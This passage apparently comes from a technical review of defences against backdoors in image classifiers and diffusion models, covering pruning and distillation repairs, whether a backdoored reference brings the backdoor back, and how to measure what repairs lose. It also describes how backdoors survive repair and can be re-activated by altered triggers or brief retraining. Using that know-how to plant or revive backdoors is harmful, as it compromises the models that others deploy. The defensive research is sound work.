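The original's smaller probabilities are especially useful for images from other datasets. A photograph of a pizza has no correct label among the CIFAR-10 classes, but the original's ten probabilities still describe how the model responds to it. When Pang and colleagues used only the original's top class as the target, accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.8% with Tiny ImageNet images and from 91.6% to 90.5% with CIFAR-10 images.

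The two papers seem to disagree about how foreign images affect the backdoor. Wei and colleagues found that images from the original training set preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in place, and that foreign images could help remove it, for instance in fine-tuning against the Blend attack. In Pang and colleagues' tests, foreign images left more of the backdoor in place. The results probably differ because training on labels for foreign images moves the weights away from the backdoored model, while matching a reference model moves them back towards it. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) also suggests that synthetic and foreign inputs can activate backdoor knowledge that clean, familiar images do not.

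Wei and colleagues propose a method for a defender whose only labelled images come from another source. The method adjusts each image slightly, by at most 0.1 per pixel, until the suspect model is more confident of the correct label. With the ImageNet photographs, this raised accuracy after fine-tuning from 76.4% to 85.1%.

Adjusting the synthetic images was not enough for Tiny ImageNet, where it raised a BadNets model's accuracy after FT-SAM from 15.4% to only 39.6%. Synthetic images that work for ten classes can evidently fail for 200. Jiang and colleagues' two comparisons used simpler datasets, and a model trained on more varied images might not be repaired as well using its own output.

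Unlabelled images should also come from a trusted source. Ma (*How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, 2025) altered images until a clean teacher assigned them to the attacker's class, and added a trigger to them. A student trained to match the teacher on those images learned a backdoor that the teacher did not have. A defender who collects images from the open web could therefore introduce a new backdoor while removing the old one.

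### Repair with a hundred images or fewer

A CIFAR-10 classifier outputs only ten numbers per image, which is very little for adjusting millions of weights. Its internal layers produce thousands of values per image. In *Few Sample Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Network Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2018) used these values to repair pruned networks that had no backdoor.

Their method works through the network one block at a time. It records what the original and the pruned block output for each image, keeping only the channels that survived pruning. It then finds the matrix Q that minimises

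Σ_i ‖Q·S_i − T_i‖²

where S_i and T_i are the pruned and original outputs for image i, with a row for each channel and a column for each position in the image. Q remixes the pruned block's channels to bring them as close as possible to the original's. No nonlinear step comes between Q and the preceding convolution, so the method can multiply Q into that layer's weights, and the network stays the same size.

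Each position in a block's map supplies an equation. If the block has 64 channels and a 32 × 32 map, one image gives 1,024 equations for the 64 unknowns in each row of Q. Neighbouring positions resemble each other, so these equations provide less information than 1,024 independent measurements would, but still more than enough. A late layer with 256 channels and a 2 × 2 map gives only four equations per image for the 256 unknowns in each row, so the defender needs at least 64 images.

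Li and colleagues removed 77% of the weights of a VGG-16 classifier, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.7% to 47.9%. Matching on 100 images raised accuracy to 90.2% in under four seconds. With 500 images it reached 91.2%, compared with 83.4% for fine-tuning on the same images and 91.5% for fine-tuning on all 50,000. Images from CIFAR-100, whose classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10, worked equally well.

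When the models are matched layer by layer, each block inherits the errors of the blocks before it, and every pruned layer must have a counterpart in the original. In *Compressing Models with Few Samples*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) instead train the whole pruned network to reproduce one set of the original's features near the end, and reuse the original's final classifier unchanged. They pruned 30% of the weights of a ResNet-34, which had 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet.

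| Repair | 50 images | 500 images | 3,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on labels | 39.0 | 51.8 | 61.0 |
| Labels and the original's output probabilities | 44.5 | 54.7 | 59.3 |
| Layer-by-layer matching (cross distillation) | 56.2 | 63.7 | 65.2 |
| Late features, after the final pooling | 61.0 | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Late features, before the final pooling | 64.1 | 67.0 | 68.4 |

Matching late features on 50 images gave a better model than fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled ones. Pooling averages each channel over the image, so matching features before pooling gives the pruned model 49 times as many numbers to reproduce. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed 70% of the channels in the early layers only. With 500 images, matching features before pooling reached 68.1% accuracy, compared with 47.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 33.2% for Li and colleagues' method.

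Newer results suggest that this approach works less well when more of the model is pruned. *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that 5% of the training data restored most of the performance after light pruning, but heavier pruning required more data. Under heavy pruning, matching internal features without labels was the least effective method, while combining feature matching with labels gave the best recovery. Diff-Cleanse prunes only 1% to 2% of the channels, which should be well within the range where matching works.

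A diffusion model starts with more values to match. Its output for a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values at each noise level, and the feature-matching term that Shirkavand and colleagues add supplies more. However, none of these few-image experiments involved a backdoor, and a defender who matches internal features copies more of the suspect model's inner workings.

### Noise and reconstructed images

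Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020), in *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, tested how well one model can be trained to match another using inputs unrelated to the task. They trained small new classifiers to match a CIFAR-10 teacher with 83.0% accuracy. The new classifiers reached 81.8% with the real training images, 47.5% with about as many images of random noise, and 72.3% with photographs of house numbers.

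The teacher assigned most of the noise to a few classes, so the student learned little about the others. Nayak and colleagues therefore kept drawing inputs until the teacher had assigned about the same number to each class. This raised the result for noise to 67.4%. House numbers, with Tiny ImageNet photographs added for balance, reached 79.2%, within three points of real data. Noise did much worse on CIFAR-100, which has more classes. Balanced noise gave 18.2% there, while the balanced photographs gave 67.2%.

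A pruned copy should learn more from noise than the students in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) did, because it keeps most of the original's weights. In that extreme case, the teacher and student share only their random starting weights. The teacher learns to read handwritten digits. The student sees only random noise and learns to copy extra outputs that played no part in the teacher's training, yet it picks up some of the teacher's skill. According to the theory summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), copying a teacher's outputs moves such a student towards the teacher under suitable conditions. This includes moving towards the parts of the teacher that a defender wants to avoid.

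In a diffusion model, pure noise is a normal input only at the last timestep. The correct output there is almost the same as the input, so the pruned model learns very little from matching it. The defender has to run a sampler to get more informative inputs. Some methods train fast one-step generators from pure noise, but *Data-free Multistep Diffusion Distillation* (2026) notes that a common loss for this is biased and reduces quality and variety.

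Diff-Cleanse discards the partly denoised images that the reference processes during sampling, along with its outputs for them. Generating 6,000 images in 50 steps each produces 300,000 such inputs, more than the 240,000 noised inputs used in the whole CIFAR-10 repair. If the defender saved these inputs and outputs, the pruned model could train on them without running the reference again. They are also the inputs that a model receives during sampling, which noised copies of finished images cover poorly at low noise levels.

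A defender can reconstruct images for the comparison from the original classifier. Tripurwar, Maurya and Dishant (2025), in *Post-Pruning Accuracy Recovery via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, start with random noise and adjust it by gradient descent so that the original assigns each image to some class with high confidence, and so that the images reproduce the averages and variances its batch-normalisation layers stored during training. The resulting images look like dreamlike textures. In their test, setting 75% of a ResNet-18's weights to zero lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 93.3% to 73.3%, and matching the original on 1,024 reconstructed images raised it to 93.1%.

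This was a coursework project on models without backdoors. It has no comparison with 1,024 real images, so it is unclear how much the reconstruction itself contributes. In a backdoored model, the stored averages would also reflect the poisoned training images.

### Choosing inputs for a particular model

For a diffusion model, generated images are a reasonable default because the defender can make as many as compute allows. A few dozen or a few hundred real images are probably more useful for checking the repair than for training. The defender can add noise to them and measure how far the repaired model's outputs are from the original's, separately for each kind of picture. With several thousand real images, it makes sense to train on most of them and fill the gaps with generated ones.

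For a classifier, a few thousand unlabelled images of the right kind are enough for output matching. Any trustworthy labels are worth adding, especially if the original model makes many mistakes. With fewer than a few hundred images, the defender should match both the outputs and the features before the final pooling.

A defender with no images of the right kind should use varied photographs from a trusted collection, balanced across the classes that the suspect model predicts. Reconstructed images are the next option, and noise is the last resort. In each case the defender should also try to reconstruct a trigger and test the repaired model with it, because measuring clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure against Blend.

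## Can the reference bring the backdoor back?

The reference is the compromised model before pruning, so the repair trains the pruned model to copy a model that still has the backdoor. The case for doing this rests on two premises. The first is that the defender runs the reference only on inputs without the trigger, so the pruned model never trains on a triggered response. The second is that pruning has already removed the channels that carried the backdoor.

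The reference affects the repair only through its outputs on the noised clean inputs. If the defender replaced it with an unattacked model that gave identical outputs on those inputs, every update would be the same, and so would the repaired model. A compromised reference can therefore do extra harm only if its outputs on those inputs contain some trace of the backdoor. Otherwise, the backdoor can return only if the pruned network still holds enough of it for ordinary training to revive, and a clean reference would then be no safer.

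The most direct evidence suggests that the reference doesn't bring the backdoor back. When Jiang and colleagues compared the two losses, the ASR fell by the same amount with the reference as without it in all eight groups of models. But they tested mostly narrow backdoors, deleted whole channels, and matched only the final output. This evidence is weaker if any of those conditions changes.

### How often does a clean input look triggered?

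When the trigger is a pattern in the starting noise, ordinary noise almost never resembles it. For example, a trigger that adds 0.5 to every value in a 14 × 14 patch of a colour image changes 588 values, so its length is 0.5 × √588, or about 12. Measured along the trigger's direction, ordinary noise has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while triggered noise has a mean of 12. An ordinary draw is closer to triggered noise than to clean noise only if it exceeds 6, which happens less than once in a billion draws. A whole CIFAR-10 repair uses 240,000 noised inputs, so it is very unlikely to include even one such draw.

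At low noise levels, the trigger has mostly faded from a poisoned input and the target image has replaced it, so how closely clean inputs resemble poisoned ones depends on the target. One TrojDiff attack makes a CIFAR-10 model generate horses. The clean data contain plenty of horses, so clean and poisoned inputs are nearly the same at these noise levels. Matching the reference on them preserves the model's ability to finish a horse, which the defender wants to keep anyway. The backdoor also needs the early steps that turn the trigger into a horse, and clean inputs don't exercise those steps.

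The TrojDiff models did show the smallest falls in ASR, 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.82 on CelebA, but these don't necessarily mean that the backdoor survived. An unattacked CIFAR-10 generator produces a horse about one time in ten, so the ASR for that target wouldn't fall to zero even if the backdoor were gone. For faces, one target was a smiling face with heavy makeup and a slightly open mouth, and the classifier used to measure success was only 80% accurate. Jiang and colleagues list the change in ASR but not the starting or final value, so readers can't tell whether any remaining ASR comes from a weakened backdoor or from how often the model produces the target anyway.

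Generated training images are a more practical risk. Suppose the compromised model generates the attacker's target from ordinary noise 1% of the time. A set of 6,000 generated images would then contain 60 copies of the target, and 40 passes over the set would use them as training inputs 2,400 times. Both losses would train the pruned model to generate the target without a trigger. If the target is a single image, the defender can find and delete the copies using the trigger search's CLIP similarity measure. This doesn't work when the target is a class of ordinary-looking images.

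### Copying a backdoor without its trigger

Experiments on classifiers show that training on clean inputs can transfer a backdoor from one network to another. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues) trains a new network of the same architecture from random weights, so it starts without a backdoor. The new network learns the true labels of a small clean set and learns to reproduce the compromised model's activation at each internal neuron. When the matching gave every neuron equal weight, the new network's attack success rate (ASR) still averaged 36% over nine attacks.

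Their remedy is to copy only what matters for the clean image at hand. For each image, a neuron gets one score for how far its activation is from its usual value, and another for how strongly the classification depends on it. Its weight w_i is the square root of the product of the two. A neuron with scores of 0.64 and 0.01 gets a weight of only 0.08, because its activation is unusual but hardly affects the result. The matching loss is

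Σ_i w_i·((f_i − g_i)/σ_i)²

where f_i and g_i are the neuron's activations in the compromised and new networks, and σ_i is the neuron's usual spread.

With these weights, the average ASR was 8.5%, and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Copying more of the original's activations raised the ASR from 8.5% to 36%. Some triggers might occasionally fool even a clean network, but that can't explain this increase.

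Xu and colleagues also tested a trigger made of ordinary objects from existing classes, so clean images contain parts of it. The attack success rate was 79% before repair, 7% after their method, and between 33% and 38% after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, ANP or NAD. They argue that the objects matter for their own classes but not for the attacker's class, so the weighting doesn't copy the link between the objects and the attacker's class.

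Diff-Cleanse matches only the final noise estimate, so it can copy far fewer such traces. Matching outputs also worked for Pang and colleagues' classifiers. But a defender with only 50 images has the strongest reason to match internal features as well, even though having so little data makes it hardest to check what else the matching copied.

### Deleted channels and zeroed channels

The original weights give a reference loss of exactly zero. If the defender only sets some weights to zero and leaves them trainable, the repair can in principle restore the original backdoored model. Deleting the channels rules out that particular solution.

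Zeroing also tends to leave the backdoor's other weights in place. If the defender zeroes a filter but not the next layer's weights for that channel, those weights keep the values they learned in the attacker's training. Once the filter starts to respond again, they pass on its output as they did before.

Jiang and colleagues' evidence against zeroing is thin, though. They show only one model that produced the attacker's target in clean sampling after they zeroed its channels. It was backdoored with the Chou attack, with a stop sign as the trigger and a shifted copy of the stop sign as the target. They present the result only in pictures, with no ASR and no matching run in which they deleted the same channels, so we can't tell from it how much safer deletion is.

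A model with two weights shows when training restores a zeroed weight. Suppose the original outputs a + 5b, where a is an ordinary feature and b is a feature that equals 1 when the trigger is present. The defender sets the weight on b to zero and trains the model to match the original on clean inputs. If b is always exactly 0 on those inputs, its weight has no gradient and stays at zero. If b varies a little around zero, independently of a, training moves its weight back toward 5. Each update multiplies the weight's distance from 5 by 1 − 2ηs², where η is the learning rate and s is the typical size of b on clean inputs. The table uses η = 0.1.

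| Typical size of b on clean inputs | Weight on b after 100 updates | Weight on b after 1,900 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original weight was 5. If the feature is ten times weaker on clean inputs, its weight returns about a hundred times more slowly, so a short repair is safer than a long one. If the defender deletes b, its weight can't return, though a real network has other features that overlap with b and could partly replace it. A network that keeps 98% of its channels certainly has the capacity for a backdoor, but after deletion it lacks a training signal that would rebuild one.

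### Artistic styles that survive pruning

Shirkavand and colleagues give the most prominent warning about distilling from an unpruned diffusion model. Their repaired model could still generate images in styles that its fine-tuning data lacked. They write that unsafe content persists in the same way, particularly when the repair uses distillation, but their results show persistence much more convincingly for styles than for unsafe content.

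They pruned Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 80% of its computation per image and fine-tuned it for 20,000 updates on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. The loss weights were 1 for the clean loss, 2 for the reference loss and 0.1 for the feature-matching loss. They then generated pictures in the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso, using 50 prompts for each painter. CLIP similarity between the pictures and the prompts was 34.44 for the original model and 34.34 for the repaired one. General image quality recovered less well. On ordinary captions, the repaired model had an FID of 22.2, compared with 15.1 for the original.

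This experiment shows that the styles survived, not that a removed style came back. Shirkavand and colleagues pruned for speed and did not try to remove the three painters' styles. Their tables also include no pruned model that was fine-tuned without distillation, so they don't show how much the reference contributed. In their test of unsafe content, however, the pruned and fine-tuned model produced less explicit content than the original on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, before they took any step to suppress it.

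Still, a style should return more readily than a narrow trigger, by the same reasoning as in the two-weight model. To paint like Van Gogh, the network uses colours, textures and outlines that it also needs for photographs of fields and night skies. Ordinary training images activate those features strongly, as in the first row of the table, so matching the reference restores them quickly. By contrast, a pair of glasses in the starting noise activates features that clean inputs hardly use. The text encoder could also still turn a painter's name into the same numbers as before, because the pruning applied to the denoising network.

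Some backdoors behave more like styles. The one that Li, Pang and colleagues planted in image-filtering diffusion models does almost the same thing as the normal process, so repairing the normal process might well restore the backdoor. The closest test in Diff-Cleanse is an attack that trains the model to respond more similarly to clean and triggered inputs. At the two penalty settings where that attack worked, the repair still lowered the ASR by 1.00, and FID ended 3.0 and 3.8 points worse. But those backdoors were fairly narrow, because they had fixed targets that the clean model would never generate.

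### Restoring and suppressing together

Shirkavand and colleagues argue that when a model is repaired first and a surviving style is suppressed afterwards, each step undoes part of the other. Suppression moves the weights away from the values that restored image quality, and further repair moves them back towards the unwanted concept.

Their method alternates the two. After every 20 ordinary repair updates, it makes one suppression update. In the general form, this update trains the model's response to an unwanted prompt c to match the frozen original's response to a neutral prompt c′:

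‖ε_θ′(x_t, t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, t, c′)‖²

The experiments used a stronger target, which starts from the noise estimate without any prompt and subtracts whatever the unwanted prompt would have added. This steers the picture away from the concept. The suppression update also includes the repair loss, with a weight of 100, to avoid damaging other images.

The table compares this with three ways of suppressing the styles after the repair. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the model with the same kind of steering, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) rewrites the layers that connect text to image, and ConceptPrune zeroes neurons that respond to the concept. The style score measures similarity to pictures the repaired model made before suppression, so the repaired model without suppression scores 100 by definition.

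| Model | Similarity to style prompts | Style score | FID on ordinary captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired, no suppression | 34.3 | 100 | 22.2 |
| Repaired, then ESD | 30.8 | 61.5 | 30.4 |
| Repaired, then UCE | 30.5 | 65.1 | 26.6 |
| Repaired, then ConceptPrune | 30.0 | 53.2 | 27.9 |
| Repair and suppression together | 26.3 | 39.0 | 22.2 |

For styles, the joint method removed more and barely worsened FID. For nudity, it mainly improved image quality, with an FID of 26.8 compared with 32.5 when ESD followed the repair. Prompts designed to get around suppression succeeded 57.0% of the time with the joint method and 62.7% when ESD followed the repair. Replacing ESD with AdvUnlearn, a stronger suppression method, had a much larger effect, lowering the joint method's rate to 32.4%.

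Shirkavand and colleagues also tried cleaning the original before using it as the reference. When they did this with ESD, adversarial prompts succeeded 59.8% of the time and FID rose to 39.1, because the pruned model picked up the damage that suppression had done to the reference. A defender who tries to remove the backdoor from the reference first may face the same problem.

### Giving the reference's clean answer to a triggered input

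The joint method needs to know which concept to suppress. A backdoor defender has something similar in the reconstructed trigger, and An, Chou and colleagues (2023), in *Elijah*, use it in much the same way. They feed the trigger to the model under repair but never to the frozen copy. Writing τ for the reconstructed trigger and T for the last timestep, the two reference terms are

‖ε_θ′(ε + τ, T) − ε_θ(ε, T)‖ + ‖ε_θ′(ε, T) − ε_θ(ε, T)‖

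Minimising the left-hand term makes the model respond to triggered noise as the original responds to the same noise without the trigger. The other term keeps the clean response unchanged. Freezing the copy matters because a model trained only to make its own two responses agree could do so by moving the clean response towards the backdoored one.

With these terms alone, the attacker's real trigger stopped working within 20 updates. But when An and colleagues ran their trigger search again, they found a different pattern that still produced the target image. Longer training might have removed that one too, but with worse image quality. They instead added the clean loss, computed on 10% of the real training data or on the same amount of generated data. In the final version, the ASR fell by 0.99 on average, and FID rose by 3%. Fine-tuning on the 10% of real data without the reference terms left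 the ASR close to 1 in the model they show.

*Elijah* doesn't prune anything, so it depends entirely on the reconstructed trigger. If the reconstruction is wrong, the left-hand term trains the model to ignore a pattern that no attacker will use. Jiang and colleagues found that on models attacked with VillanDiffusion, *Elijah*'s reconstructed triggers activated the backdoor at most 12% of the time, against 83% or more for triggers from their own method. An and colleagues report near-complete removal on such models, and neither paper explains the disagreement.

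More recent defences, including the one in *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling*, divide the inputs in the same way. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, Wang and colleagues describe another, SKD-CAG, for text-to-image models. The teacher is the poisoned model given a clean prompt, and the student is the model given a prompt containing the trigger. The student learns to match the teacher's noise estimates and its attention maps, which link words to parts of the picture.

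Wang and colleagues object that the defender must know the trigger words to use this kind of method, and that it can fail when the trigger is an ordinary word. If the attacker has made "dog" produce a zebra, training the model to remove that link can also destroy its ability to generate dogs. Their own repair uses a reference model to build contrasting examples from varied prompts, then changes the backdoored model only around the timesteps where a detector found abnormal behaviour. They report that it disabled 98.5% of triggered samples on average, with a mild loss of quality.

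### Fine-tuning the reference first

Unlike Diff-Cleanse, *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) changes the teacher before using it. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on the clean images and uses that copy as the teacher. The backdoored student then learns from both the labels and the teacher's attention maps. An attention map sums the squared activations of all channels at each position in the image, so it shows where a layer responds but not which channels respond.

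With 5% of the training data, the average ASR over six attacks was 37% after fine-tuning alone and 7% after NAD, and accuracy fell by about 2.7 points in both cases. Li and colleagues also tried using the unchanged backdoored model as the teacher for its fine-tuned copy. This lowered the ASR only slightly, while a fine-tuned teacher lowered the same student's ASR drastically. So the teacher's state made a large difference in these classifiers, even though every training image was clean. But Li and colleagues didn't prune the student, so the neurons that carried the backdoor were still there.

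Li and colleagues suggest that attention maps help because they pass a gradient to backdoor neurons that clean images don't activate. The formula doesn't support this for a neuron that clean images don't activate at all, because the derivative of a squared activation is zero when the activation is zero. The maps could help with neurons that clean images activate weakly, which are the ones matching is most likely to bring back.

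They also warn against training for too long, because the fine-tuned teacher keeps some of the backdoor and the student had begun to overfit to it after 20 passes. They recommend stopping when accuracy on held-out images levels off, after about five passes. Diff-Cleanse makes 40 passes against a reference whose backdoor is fully intact. Deleting the channels seems to make up for that, since the ASR is still low at the end of the run, but Jiang and colleagues didn't test it any earlier.

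### Repaired models that relearn the backdoor

A backdoor can remain even when the ASR is low after repair. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly trained classifiers repaired with different defences on data that included a few triggered examples. The ASR rose quickly for every practical defence they tested, recovering by about 82% on average after ANP and about 85% after the fine-tuning defence FST. Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training. In Iwahana and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on clean traffic signs alone also revived a pruned backdoor, so poisoned data isn't always necessary.

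One repair that Min and colleagues tested held up. They fine-tuned the model on images with the attacker's real trigger and the correct labels, which a defender normally can't do. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the later training.

To find out why, they mixed the weights of each repaired model with those of its backdoored original and measured the ASR of the mixtures. For models repaired by ordinary defences, the ASR rose above 20% once more than half of the mixture came from the backdoored model. For models that had trained on the real trigger, it stayed at or below 2% until the backdoored share passed about 80%. The ordinary defences had stopped at the first weights that gave a low ASR, which were close to the backdoored ones.

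This is a concern for matching with a reference, because the repair starts from the backdoored model's remaining weights and trains the model to behave like the backdoored one on clean inputs. That training does little to move the weights far away. Min and colleagues propose a defence meant to move them further. At each update, it takes a step from the current weights towards the backdoored ones, computes the gradient at that point on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, all with correct labels, and applies that gradient to the current weights. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the later training. On Tiny ImageNet, it rose from 1.6% to 7.5%. The defence reduced accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

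Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for the backdoor inside the repaired network. They pick the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compare their activity on triggered images across three models. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

(S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

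where S is a model's similarity to the backdoored model, from 0 to 1. A repaired model with a similarity of 0.8, where a clean model has 0.3, scores 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The coefficient stayed high after repairs that had brought the ASR close to zero.

That measure probably overstates the danger. A repaired model shares most of its weights with the backdoored one, so their neurons would behave similarly on almost any image, while the neurons of a separately trained clean model need not correspond to the backdoored model's. Stronger evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who made the backdoors work again by slightly altering the triggers, without changing the repaired model. Min and colleagues did this too, and their altered inputs had little effect on clean models, so ordinary vulnerability to adversarial inputs doesn't explain the result.

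All of these tests used classifiers or image–text models, and ANP zeroes neurons without deleting them. It is unknown whether a diffusion model with deleted channels relearns its backdoor as quickly. Jiang and colleagues tested their repaired models only with the attacker's original trigger.

### Checks for a defender who lacks the real trigger

A defender can run the trigger search several times on the compromised model, use one of the resulting patterns for pruning and keep the others for testing. Jiang and colleagues note that many different patterns activate the same backdoor, so a test that used only the pattern that guided the pruning would be too easy to pass. The defender can measure the attack success rate of the held-back patterns after pruning, and then every few passes during fine-tuning, to see whether the repair is bringing the backdoor back. If the rate rises, repeating the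 fine-tuning with the clean loss alone would show whether the reference is responsible.

The defender should also repeat the search on the repaired model, because An and colleagues found this way that their first version had left a working trigger. Reporting how similar the triggered outputs are to the target, as they do, reveals partial returns of the backdoor that a strict pass-or-fail threshold would miss.

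Outputs generated without a trigger also need checking, because the zeroed model in Diff-Cleanse produced its target without one. If the target appears once in a thousand images, a batch of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including it. The 10,000 images that a defender generates to compute FID are therefore enough, if someone searches them for near-copies of the target. If the target is a class, such as horses, the defender has to compare how often the class appears with and without a test pattern.

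The weight-mixing test also works with a reconstructed trigger. If the model has had channels deleted, the defender first has to delete the same channels from the original so that the weights line up. If the ASR climbs when only a little of the original is mixed into the repaired model, that would be a reason not to let anyone fine-tune the repaired model on data from untrusted sources.

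## What does the repaired model lose that average scores hide?

A repaired model can pass every check for a returning backdoor, score well on FID, and still respond to many clean inputs differently from the original. Average utility is how well a model does over a whole set of inputs. Fidelity is how closely the repaired model reproduces the original's clean behaviour on each input. Suppose two classifiers each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly but get different pictures wrong. They have the same accuracy but give different answers on 20 pictures.

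Jiang and colleagues measure clean utility by FID alone, so the fidelity of their repaired models is unknown. That matters a great deal to a hospital that uses a model to generate scans of a rare tumour, though perhaps not to someone who only wants attractive faces.

### Why FID can stay low

FID reduces each set of images to the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its Inception features. With r for real images and g for generated ones, it is

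‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Nothing in this formula links a particular starting noise to a particular image. If a repair exchanged the outputs of two starting noises, FID would not change at all.

Very different sets of images can also have the same feature mean and covariance. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted them until their feature mean and covariance matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, compared with 58.6 for 512 real photographs (lower is better). An ordinary repair wouldn't produce such images, because it doesn't optimise FID directly.

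A repair is more likely to lose a rare kind of image than a common one. Suppose a single feature has a variance of 1 within each kind, and its mean for the rare kind is 3 units from its mean for the other images. If the rare kind makes up 1% of the images and the repaired model stops producing it, the overall mean moves by 0.03 and the standard deviation falls from 1.044 to 1. The squares of these changes add up to 0.003. If the kind makes up 10% of the images, the sum is 0.21, about 75 times as much. A kind that differs more from the rest would have a larger effect, but the sum would still depend heavily on its share of the images.

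Experiments that remove whole classes give mixed results on how well average scores reflect the loss. In *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022), a Fréchet distance for time series changed little when only a few classes were missing, then rose sharply as more were removed. *Improving the Evaluation of Generative Models with Fuzzy Logic* (2020) replaced real classes with unfamiliar ones, one at a time. FID rose almost steadily on CIFAR-100 but levelled off on CIFAR-10 after three classes had been replaced.

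Even when FID rises, the cause is unclear. Chen points out that swapping the two sets of images leaves FID unchanged, so it can't distinguish too little variety from too much. *Random Conditioning with Distillation for Data-Efficient Diffusion Model Compression* (2025) also warns that FID fluctuates too much for fine comparisons. The average rise of 3.4 points after a Diff-Cleanse repair could come from slightly worse pictures throughout or from the loss of a few kinds of picture.

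### Comparing the two models on the same input

A direct test gives both models the same noised input and subtracts their noise estimates:

δ_t = ε_θ′(x_t, t) − ε_θ(x_t, t)

The squared length of δ_t is the reference loss, so the defender already computes it during the repair. But training reports usually average it over all timesteps, and a low average can hide a large difference at one noise level. The defender should measure the loss separately at each level, on images that the repair didn't use. Low noise levels need particular attention because Diff-Cleanse chooses its channels using only inputs close to pure noise.

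Fang, Ma and Wang (2023), in *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models*, the paper that introduced Diff-Pruning, worked out how such a difference spreads through sampling. It changes the next image by

(1−α_t) / (√α_t·√(1−ᾱ_t)) · δ_t

in size, and every later step then starts from the changed image. Errors at high noise tend to alter objects and shapes, while errors at low noise alter fine detail. Later steps may also correct part of an early error, so the defender can't predict the final picture from δ_t alone.

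To compare final images, the defender starts both models from the same random noise. If the sampler adds noise at later steps, that noise must match too. Fang and colleagues measure similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches and equals 1 for identical images. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10 generators and measures pruning by the share of computation removed.

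| Model | FID | SSIM with the original's images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.19 | 1.000 |
| 16% pruned | 4.62 | 0.942 |
| 44% pruned | 5.29 | 0.932 |
| 56% pruned | 6.36 | 0.922 |
| 70% pruned | 9.33 | 0.909 |
| New network, same size as the 44% model | 5.39 | 0.905 |

The new network started from random weights and never trained on the original's outputs, yet its SSIM was 0.905. Diffusion models trained on the same data tend to turn the same noise into the same picture. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) found that images from independently trained CIFAR-10 models were often visually indistinguishable, and *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) found matching images even across different model designs. Two models can therefore score 0.905 with little in common beyond their training data.

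Relative to that baseline of 0.905, the lightest pruning lost about 60% of the original's extra similarity, (1 − 0.942)/(1 − 0.905), while FID rose by only 0.43. On 64 × 64 faces, the best pruned model had a better FID than the original (6.24 versus 6.48), but its SSIM was 0.885, barely above the 0.869 of a network trained from scratch.

Fang and colleagues retrained their pruned models on the full dataset with the ordinary clean loss. Diff-Cleanse should preserve more similarity to the unpruned original because it trains against a reference and prunes far less, but Jiang and colleagues don't report a same-seed score that would confirm this.

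### Looking for missing kinds of image

Same-seed comparisons average over images too, so a rare kind of image can disappear without much effect on the mean SSIM. Computing FID separately for each class can help. *TinyGAN* (2020) uses the average of these scores, called intra-FID, but a defender should also look at the individual scores. If the model generates images without class labels, a separate classifier has to sort them first.

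These scores are hard to interpret for small classes because FID is higher when there are fewer images. In Chen's tests, the FID between two sets of real CIFAR-10 images was 24.3 with 2,000 images per set and 2.0 with 25,000. A class score from 1,000 images means little by itself, so the defender needs to compare the original and repaired models using equal numbers of images.

Counting the images in each class is simpler. Among 10,000 generated images, a class that makes up 1% should appear about 100 times, give or take 10, so a fall to 50 would be obvious. A class that makes up 0.1% should appear about 10 times, give or take 3, so a fall to 5 could easily be chance, and the defender would have to generate more images.

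Recall is the share of real images that lie close to some generated image in feature space, so it needs no class labels. However, a few generated images can be enough for a whole region to count as covered. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) started with equal numbers of the ten handwritten digits and gradually replaced the digits 1 to 9 with zeros. FID rose along the way, but standard recall did not change until those nine digits had completely disappeared.

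Newer measures of coverage are meant to fix this, but it is uncertain how well they do. Räisä and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, ran simple sanity checks on the existing measures of image quality and variety, and every measure failed many of them. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes a replacement and tests it with the same checks. That paper's runs of the original code gave seven results that differed from the published ones, because the random seeds changed between runs.

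### Class by class after a backdoor repair

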